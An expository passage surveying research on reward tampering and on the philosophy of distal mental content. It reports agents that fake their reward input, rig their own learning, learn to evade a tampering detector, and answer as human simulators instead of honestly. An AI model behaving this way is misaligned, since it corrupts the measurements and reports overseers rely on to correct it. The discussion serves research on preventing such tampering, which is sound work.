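Everitt and colleagues returned to the incentive in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, using *causal influence diagrams*. These show the agent's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the rewards as points, joined by arrows that mean "can affect". An agent can have a reason to influence something only if the arrows lead from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward, and even then it may have no such reason.

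Cohen's sheet of paper is a case of what they call tampering with the reward function's input. The agent's action changes how the camera's picture relates to the world, which changes the picture and therefore the reward. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for diamonds in a goal area, but both the agent and the reward function see only four squares at a time. By stepping on a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. The fake stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent earns the most by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then looking at the goal area.

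One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. An agent could then be rewarded only if it had taken the right steps, which in this example are to move one up, move one to the right and then stop. Everitt and his co-authors show that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. They add that a designer who knew the policy could more easily program it directly.

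The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea and computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens should still know where the real ones are, so the fake adds no reward. This works if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds and the reward function can extract that information from them. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the diamonds only if their real positions could affect a later observation.

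Reading the beliefs gets harder if the model changes. Suppose it represents a 90% belief in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the training. Everitt and his co-authors show that an agent has no such motive if it plans as though its present model will never change, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

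They also analysed agents that treat the true reward as a hidden quantity and learn about it from data people provide. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the true reward, so the agent cannot change its goal. Under some further assumptions, its only possible reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. That would usually be welcome, though they note that it might include forcefully interrogating the user.

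Such an agent needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the data given each possible true reward. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent cannot learn this likelihood from its data because it never observes the true reward, so its designers have to specify it. For the box and the camera, they would have to specify that a covered camera gives no information about the display. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. Designers can also make the agent trust the data too little, and an agent that wrongly considers its users unreliable will ignore their corrections.

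### Learning processes that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked what a learning process must be like so that the agent cannot steer it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever answer comes first. Being a banker is easier and earns 10 under the banker's reward function, while being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what it knows about its parents.

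If the parents are certain to agree, but the child does not know on which career, the process is *uninfluenceable*. The right career is then a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either parent.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process *riggable*. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it 1 unit of reward under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. It accepts that loss to get the easier goal. Armstrong and his co-authors proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a certain loss of reward under all of them.

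An intermediate case arises when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the choice of parent cannot change the average outcome, and the process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world settles the right career.

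An agent can sometimes exploit even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The chance that the reward will be for a white victory is one half either way, so this does not rig the process, but the agent will reverse the reward because losing is easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's restriction likewise leaves the agent's average belief unchanged, but their agent has only one action, so it cannot exploit a reversal as the chess player does.

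Armstrong and colleagues showed that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart's reward functions may be odd, though. In the case with four equally likely combinations, a child whose parents would both say "banker" would have to value 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

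They tested the career example on a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands next to the agent's starting square, the mother is two squares away in the other direction, and the money and the stethoscope are each one step away. The agent may go straight to the money or the stethoscope without asking either parent, and it then gives each career a weight of one half. They took the mother's answer as correct.

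| What the parents will say | What the agent learns to do | Value by its own estimate | True value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
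| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only the answer itself changes its reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents because it knows they would both say "doctor". Its own estimate is then much higher than the true value, so a designer who looked only at the estimate would think the agent was doing well.

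The figures in the last column come from agents that Armstrong and his co-authors built to use a counterfactual. Each agent pursues the answer it would have got if it had followed a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother, rather than the answer it actually gets. In their example, an agent that must maximise the reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note is pointless, because a forgery contains no information about what that person would have written.

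For Everitt and colleagues, an advantage of this approach is that designers do not have to specify a likelihood. The agent can learn how people set its reward function and then work out what they would have done under the default policy, as long as people would behave in that case as they do in the real one. The drawback is that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the default policy.

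Armstrong and his co-authors think that a process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance. In the career example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the agent could apply to the world. If they defined an answer only by its sound, a recording of the mother saying "banker" would count as an answer.

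## When feedback from elsewhere can settle the question

In the example with ten rooms, the agent could not tell which two readings were false, because it could learn a room's reward only by standing in that room. If it had also received readings of that reward in other rooms, it could have compared them. Everitt and colleagues proved that such comparisons can reveal the true reward if there are enough readings and not too many of them are false. Several later proposals for training AI systems depend on a similar condition, and it is often unclear whether it holds.

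### Self-observing states and decoupled feedback

A state is *self-observing* if the agent learns the state's reward only while in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state is self-observing. The house robot receives a reward of 1 in the shower, and the feedback it gets elsewhere, such as in the kitchen, gives no information about the shower's reward, so it can't contradict the shower's reading if that reading is false.

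The alternative is *decoupled feedback*. In each state s, the agent receives the name of a randomly picked state s′ and a report of the reward for s′. The report is blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reward is the special case where every report about a state other than the current one is blank.

Everitt and his co-authors illustrate the difference with two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false reports about itself and about the other state.

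| | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary reward, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because it would mean both states' reports were false. If B is corrupt, both states may be worth 0, and if A is corrupt, both may be worth 1. With decoupled feedback, A and B give the same two reports, so if either report were false, both states would have to be corrupt. The agent knows this is impossible, so it can conclude that the true rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B.

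### How many reports are enough

Theorem 19 extends this to any finite number of states. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it knows which states (if any) are safe, meaning that their reports are always correct, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

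- It can receive a report about s′ in a safe state.
- It can receive reports about s′ in more than 2q different states.

In the first case, the agent can believe the report from the safe state. In the second, at most q reports are false, so more than q are correct. The correct reports all agree, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The rest of the proof shows that an agent wandering at random will eventually collect all the reports it needs.

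In the ten-room example, up to two rooms could be corrupt, so the agent would need reports about each room from five rooms to guarantee a correct majority. With only four, two reports could be correct and two false. If a room showed 1.0 but was really worth 0.1, at least three of the five reports would give 0.1, and the agent would not settle there.

The proof gives an upper limit on the expected time of

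4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and D the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, two actions and D = 3, this comes to 768,000 steps. An agent that explored sensibly should need far fewer. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time. Without decoupled feedback, its worst-case regret in the ten rooms was 0.9 per step.

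### Faults that every report shares

The theorem depends on the limit q. Without it, the agent cannot distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where every state is corrupt in the same way. In the two-state example, A and B might both report the opposite of the truth, like the inverted twin in the no-free-lunch theorem.

Assuming a limit on the number of corrupt states makes sense for faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a wet sensor or a covered camera. Everitt and his co-authors defend the assumption on these grounds, but add that human errors probably call for other assumptions. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the shower is a good place for a robot will say so wherever the robot is when it asks.

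In the box and camera example, decoupled feedback would give the agent evidence against some versions of the message hypothesis. Suppose the box also displays the previous day's value. On Monday, a sheet of paper reading 1.00 covers the camera while the box displays 0.64. On Tuesday, the paper is gone, and the agent receives a report that Monday was worth 0.64. If a day were worth whatever the camera saw that day, the report should have been 1.00. The agent therefore has evidence against this version of the hypothesis that it could not have gotten from rewards alone.

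But the agent could instead suppose that a day is worth whatever number its memory finally holds for that day. Tuesday's report fits this hypothesis, and so would any other report, because every report reaches the agent through its memory. The theorem assumes that the set of corrupt states is fixed, but an agent that could overwrite its memory could also corrupt every state it visited afterwards.

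### Learning from people's choices and stories

Everitt and colleagues point out that some existing methods provide decoupled feedback. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches an expert who knows the true reward. If the expert chooses one action over another, the states that follow are probably worth at least as much as those the other action would have led to. An agent could also learn values from stories, which describe what people think of all kinds of events, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of a situation.

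They consider stories and evaluations the safest of these, because an agent can hear about almost any state from almost any other. The agent can learn from an expert's choice only about states that the expert could reach from the current one, so it may have few places from which to check a mistake. For example, it might misread something the expert does in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and greatly overrate that state.

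An agent that learns from stories might still find a state where the only stories it receives are about its own greatness. Reports from elsewhere could correct this because the fault is local to that state. But if people consistently make the same mistakes, their choices and stories will share those mistakes, and collecting more choices or stories will not help. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot separate people's goals from their mistakes without assuming something about how people choose.

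### Decoupled approval

It may be enough for the agent to avoid learning to tamper, even if it never finds out which reports are false. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this. The agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

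Suppose an assistant can either work, which its supervisor scores at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. The supervisor scores pressing the button at 0. If the assistant receives scores for the actions it takes, it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

With decoupled approval, the assistant picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. If it presses the button half the time, pressing adds an average of 5 to the score, whichever action it asks about. The average score is therefore 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing. Working scores 1 more, as it should, so the assistant learns to work.

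The general argument is short. Let π(k | s) be the probability that the agent asks about action k in state s, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval and c the amount that tampering adds. The learning rule changes the agent's parameters by the observed score times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. On average, the change is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

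The last term splits into two factors because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average change.

Uesato and his co-authors tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback the agent receives, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

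| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
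| True reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval and looking only one step ahead, and the rest came from decoupling. Agents that received approval for the actions they took did not seek out the blocks, but threw them around if they came across them on the way to the apples.

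The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was as good as the researchers could make it. A person would find the task harder, partly because they would have to judge actions the agent did not take.

The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. An error shared in this way is harmless because it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to approve of being persuaded. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if the agent rarely tries such actions.

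### Detecting tampered measurements

The agent in the second row of the table learned with a tampering detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not been trained on. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for being caught, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each of them a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

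*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, provides test cases for detection methods. The spinning agent shows why a detector that does well on a fixed set of cases can still fail once an agent has a reason to get past it. Roger and his co-authors suggested three directions for further work, which were better benchmarks, better techniques, and training a policy and measuring success more directly. They thought much of this was possible with the AI systems of the time. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues still listed similar benchmarks among the work they hoped to see.

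### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that covers a camera must understand that the camera is covered, so people might be able to find out by asking it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to train a system to answer such questions truthfully. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good.

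Some plans that look good might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and his co-authors therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. They could let a weak AI run the vault, for example, so that any tampering would be obvious. But at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly:

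- The *direct translator* translates the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same training error, so the data do not favour either. Their answers differ once a plan is clever enough to fool people. If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If people had mislabelled even a few training cases, the human simulator would fit the data better, because it would reproduce their mistakes. The stray sheet of paper counted against the referent hypothesis in the same way.

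Installing more cameras would give people more reports to compare. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it could fail against sophisticated plans and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. In terms of Theorem 19, a more capable AI can corrupt more of the reports.

If the data cannot distinguish the two reporters, designers can try to make training favour the direct translator in some other way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator needs only the plan and the video, so its answers should change less. However, a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers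 would then vary as much as required without being more truthful.

### The impossibility theorem

 Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and they prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will give the evaluator's answers, mistakes included.
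- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own honest ones.

In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. An agent could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

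The second result applies to any training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. Such a method cannot guarantee honesty, though the result does not show that dishonesty is likely. A method that also took into account how agents reach their answers might distinguish between them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this.

### Separating what people wrote from what is true

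Language models learn mostly from text, where the message is a sentence and the referent is what the sentence is about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and others, gives the example of a model whose training data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". The model should not treat the sentence as true just because someone wrote it. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own.

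Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with Cohen again among the authors, explain how the system would separate "someone wrote that S" from "S is true":

1. Software converts every source into a record. Most records state only that a certain person or organisation made a claim at a certain time and place. The software records something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement.
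2. Whenever a record states that someone claimed S, the system must include "S is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record.
3. The system learns to give these hidden variables probabilities, aiming for the posterior that Bayes' theorem would give after all the records.

Users can then ask about "S is true" directly. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record that the society claimed this is correct, but the claim itself fits badly with the other records and should get a very low probability.

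Whether this works depends on how the sources came to make their claims. Suppose five sources say that a chemical compound has some property, and each is four times as likely to say so if it does than if it doesn't. If the sources are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. If four of them copied the fifth, together they multiply the odds by only 4. If all five would have made the claim whether or not it was true, they don't change the odds, and adding more such sources wouldn't help. Everitt and colleagues found this limit, and separating statements from facts does not remove it.

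Direct measurements can help, because they play the same role as safe states. One reliable laboratory test could outweigh all five sources. But the software has to describe the measurement carefully. If a covered camera reads 1.00 and the software records "the box displayed 1.00", it has stored a falsehood as a fact. The record "the camera read 1.00" would be true, and what the box displayed would remain a hidden variable. The software therefore has to distinguish between a claim and its truth for instruments as well as people. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must achieve but give no algorithm, and they expect the software to make occasional errors.

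The trained system could also come to treat "S is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say S", which would make it a kind of human simulator. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all at once, and that a wrong meaning would take longer to describe and explain the records less well. They present this as an assumption to test in any real system.

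Their reply is most convincing where measurements sometimes contradict what people say, because the two meanings then predict different records. It is weaker for questions without measurements. To explain people's statements, the system already needs a detailed model of what they would say, so the wrong meaning might take very few extra bits, just as the message hypothesis does for an agent that already understands cameras.

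Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises. Training that reached this minimum would distinguish an honest system from a simulator, so the second impossibility result would not apply. But for questions whose answers nobody knows, whether an objective rewards the right probabilities depends on the same assumptions about meaning. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a system might have beliefs it cannot put into words.

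Even the exact posterior would not settle the original question about the box and the camera, because an undisturbed record leaves the prior odds unchanged. A system that worked as Bengio and colleagues intend would report those odds. It would also have no reason from its training to cover the camera to find out more, because the training does not reward it for the effects of its answers.

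## The same problem in the philosophy of mental content

When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly produces a pattern of activity in the frog's retina, which leads to a brain state that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Most people would say this brain state represents something in front of the frog. But the state correlates about equally well with every link in the chain, so why does it represent the fly and not the pattern on the retina? Philosophers call this the *problem of distal content*. The fly is the distal (more distant) cause of the state, and the retinal pattern is a proximal (nearer) one. Cohen took his names for the referent and message hypotheses from this problem.

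The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a reason to think that perception represents the distal object. If you saw a chair across the room only as light or as activity in your retinas, you would not try to walk over and sit on it. Most philosophers who work on the problem want a naturalistic explanation of how perception represents such objects, meaning one that doesn't assume that somebody already meant something by a brain state.

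### Distance and disjunction

According to what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. A small fox has now caused one of her cat thoughts, so under this theory those thoughts mean "a cat or a small fox", and she was right. The same reasoning makes every mistake correct, which philosophers call the *disjunction problem*.

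Cats and foxes cause the same state on different occasions, whereas a fly acts through the retinal pattern, so both are causes on the same occasion. Counting only what causes the state in good light and at close range, where nobody confuses a fox with a cat, could exclude the foxes. It would not exclude the retinal pattern, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, an animal seen in perfect conditions still acts through the retina.

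In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson separates both from the further question of whether the frog sees the fly as a fly, as food or as a small dark moving thing. All three are properties of the same distal object. The boat that circled a lagoon to hit targets raises this kind of question, because hitting targets and winning are both facts about the race. The box and the camera instead raise the problem of distance.

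Correlations alone do not seem to be enough to determine mental content. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) examined 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. The better-known answers to these problems all add something to correlation.

### Several routes to one cause

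Fred Dretske started from the idea that a state indicates a condition if, while the channel works, the state never occurs without the condition. An indicator in this sense cannot be wrong, so he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can misrepresent. On the usual account, the function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured past traits of that type. Some philosophers hold that learning can also create functions.

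In 1986, Dretske described a difficulty with this, using the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A person with a bar magnet can draw them up into oxygenated water, where they die. The magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bacteria's evolutionary history doesn't settle which function is the right one, because natural selection favoured bacteria that found the sediment by following the field.

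The bacteria have only one way of detecting the sediment, but Dretske thought the answer becomes clearer for animals with several. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either puts its brain into the same state. The state is therefore not about the snake's look alone or its sound alone. It might still be about "the look or the sound", so Dretske added that the animal must be able to learn new cues. If the rat later learns to recognise the snake's smell, the old list of cues is incomplete. Any longer list may also become incomplete, and the only thing common to all the cues is the snake.

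One could object that the rat's list is still finite at any moment, so the state could mean that list now and a longer one next month. Garson replies that the mechanism in the rat has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, and that no mechanism in the rat has the function of responding to any particular list.

This reply works against lists of stimuli, but the phrase "whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits" also describes something proximal, and it covers every cue the rat will ever use. It resembles the message hypothesis about the computer's memory in this respect. Dretske's requirement is also a problem for innate perception, because an animal that could not learn new cues would have no definite distal content. By 1988 he seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, which leaves the innate cases unexplained.

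### Which causal law depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which uses neither functions nor learning, considers what would happen if particular causal laws failed. Suppose that dogs trigger a certain brain state and that foxes in bad light trigger it too. Foxes trigger it only when someone mistakes them for dogs, so they would stop triggering it if dogs did, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. The law about foxes depends on the law about dogs and not the other way round, a relation Fodor called *asymmetric dependence*, so the state means "dog".

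The same test gives the wrong answer about distance. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs can trigger the state only by producing one particular retinal pattern.

1. If that pattern no longer triggered the state, dogs would no longer trigger it either.
2. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer trigger the state, but the pattern still would.
3. The law about dogs therefore depends on the law about the pattern and not the other way round, so the state means the pattern.

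A reward that reaches an agent through one camera fits this description. If someone covers the box, the number in the camera's picture still determines the reward, so by Fodor's test the reward is about the message.

In reality, dogs produce many different retinal patterns, as well as sounds and smells. If one pattern lost its effect, dogs could still trigger the state through the others, so the law about dogs doesn't depend on the law about any one pattern. But the laws about patterns don't depend on the law about dogs either, since all dogs could come to look and sound different while each old pattern kept its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may then be no basic law on which the rest depend, in which case the theory gives the state no meaning. Fodor had two reasons for thinking that his theory does not lead to proximal meanings, and Adams and Aizawa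 (1997) dispute his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

### What the signal is for

Ruth Millikan looks at how an organism uses the state. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the beavers that dive when they hear the splash are consumers. Diving saves them if there is danger and wastes their energy if there isn't, so the splash means danger at that time and place. Papineau similarly derives the content of monkeys' alarm calls from what the monkeys that hear them do, in *Teleosemantics*.

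The frog's visual system is the producer of an internal state, and the system that controls its tongue is the consumer. To find the state's content, Millikan asks what had to be true on the past occasions when the consumer's success helped frogs survive. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the state is about food and not about retinal images, which provide no nourishment. Unlike Dretske's answer, this one works for an animal that has only one way of detecting its food and cannot learn another.

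Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy being in. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to look at something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that a place is free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were surrounded by snorf.

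Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes the properties that a state represents from those that cause it, and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. These replies may defend the theory of meaning successfully, but the kimu will still respond to the flag in the same way. A signal's history can give it a distal meaning even if the animal that receives it still pursues something nearer.

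Karen Neander returned to the producer of the representation, the perceptual system. In her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever that system has the function of responding to when it produces the state. Selection can favour only responses that past systems were able to make, and a frog's eyes do not respond to nutritional value. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* illustrates this with a group of cells in the toad's visual system. They respond to a piece of cardboard if it is small, elongated and moving along its own length, but not to food without those features. On Neander's theory, the toad therefore represents something with those features, not something edible.

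The toad's visual system also responds to light, and Neander agrees that this is one of its functions. She excludes light from the content by arguing that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) argued that even Neander's theory does not solve the problem. Garson describes one of Schulte's cases, in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap only at red ones. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, so by Neander's rule it should see potassium, but she wants perception to represent visible features. Garson thinks this case belongs to a different problem, since redness and potassium are both properties of the insect and neither is on the toad's retina. If he is right, Neander's rule may give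 the wrong property but still give the correct object.

### Constancy, and histories in which nothing varied

Schulte's own solution uses *perceptual constancy*, the ability to keep track of a stable feature while the signals from it change. The image of an object 1 cm high covers 2 degrees of a toad's retina when the object is far away and 32 degrees when it is very close, but the toad's cells respond in the same way both times. An object of the right kind, unlike any single retinal pattern, was present on all the past occasions when the cells did what selection favoured. Schulte concludes that the cells' state represents the object.

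As with Dretske's rat, one could still say that the state represents a long list of retinal patterns. Schulte excludes this by requiring the content to be the most natural normal cause, meaning the one that least resembles such a list. If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the most immediate. Garson objects that the preference for natural causes is ad hoc, and that constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes, limited to one of the senses. Schulte could answer that he set out to explain only perception, but this does not justify the preference for natural causes.

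Balthazar raises a problem that is closer to the one about reward. It concerns imaginary animals whose ancestors had a visual system that could recognise a colour under many kinds of light, but never used this ability because the light where they lived never changed. The object always produced the same light at the eye, which always produced the same brain state. The object and the light at the eye therefore always occurred together, so both count as normal causes. If they are also equally natural, Schulte's preference for the more immediate cause would seem to favour the light.

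This is the undisturbed history again, over many generations. Balthazar considers it a minor objection, because Schulte could amend the theory or accept the result for such unusual animals. But an engineer who keeps a camera clean and well lit creates this situation on purpose. Balthazar's main argument is that some proximal stimulation passes Schulte's test even when conditions have varied, because of how light and surfaces interact.

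### What could settle what a reward is about

The theories disagree about a reward that has always come through one working camera.

| Theory | What it adds to correlation | What such a reward would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Function, several routes and learning | Unsettled, because there is only one route |
| Fodor | Which causal laws would survive if others failed | The signal |
| Millikan | The conditions under which the user of the signal succeeded | The world, if the designers kept agents because they improved it |
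| Neander | Function, and the order of means and ends | The world, if the camera is there to report on the box |
| Schulte | Function, and signals that varied while the object did not | Unsettled at best, because nothing separated the signal from the object |

Reward is an easier case than perception in one respect, because it has designers. The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either one. The column is a thermometer if its function is to indicate temperature. In the same way, a reward can be about how good the world is because the designers built the channel to report this. If a sheet of paper makes the camera read 1.00 when the box displays 0.64, the reward is false. We can appeal to the designers' intentions to explain what a reward means, but a philosopher who wants to explain how thoughts get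 their meaning cannot, because intentions are themselves thoughts.

The function that designers assign to a reward need not leave any trace in the rewards the agent receives. Suppose two laboratories have the same kind of box, camera and agent. The designers in one want the agent to make the world better, while those in the other are testing cameras and want to reward the agent for whatever number appears in the picture. If nothing ever comes between box and camera, the two agents could receive identical rewards that mean different things. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of function-based theories of mental content tend to agree that two beings who are physically identical from the skin inwards can have thoughts about different things.

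The facts that give a signal its meaning can therefore differ from the facts that would let a receiver learn that meaning. Fodor used this gap to object to Dretske's earlier theory, on which a state gets its function during training. Suppose a student learns the concept "dog" from examples chosen by a teacher, and mistakes a fox for a dog just after training ends. The same fox would have had the same effect just before training ended. What the student learned therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog", unless we count what the teacher intended. Fodor argued that a naturalistic theory may not appeal to that intention. An agent that learns from reward has a more practical problem, because its data do not include the intention.

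Animals face this difficulty too. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on what fraction of light the surface reflects and how brightly it is lit. Under 100 units of light, a white surface that reflects 80% sends back 80 units, and so does a grey surface that reflects 20% under 400 units. Balthazar calls the visual system's task mathematically underdetermined because there are too few known quantities to calculate a unique answer. Animals usually manage anyway, partly because evolution has built in useful assumptions. Evolution could do this because there was a test outside the visual system. Frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry, even if those things looked like prey.

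An agent that learns only from its reward has no such test, because covering the camera counts as a success under its own learning rule. Several routes would help it only as much as decoupled feedback does, and decoupled feedback does not test the hypothesis about the last link.

The order of means and ends is more promising, because an agent that understood people could work it out. It might read the designers' notes, or reason that people would use a camera to read a box that measures the good of the world, but wouldn't build the box just so the camera could read it. It would then know what its reward means from evidence that did not come through the reward. It might not act on this knowledge, just as a kimu that knew Millikan's theory would know that its brain state means "no snorf here" but might still run to the red flag.

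### Pointing at what matters

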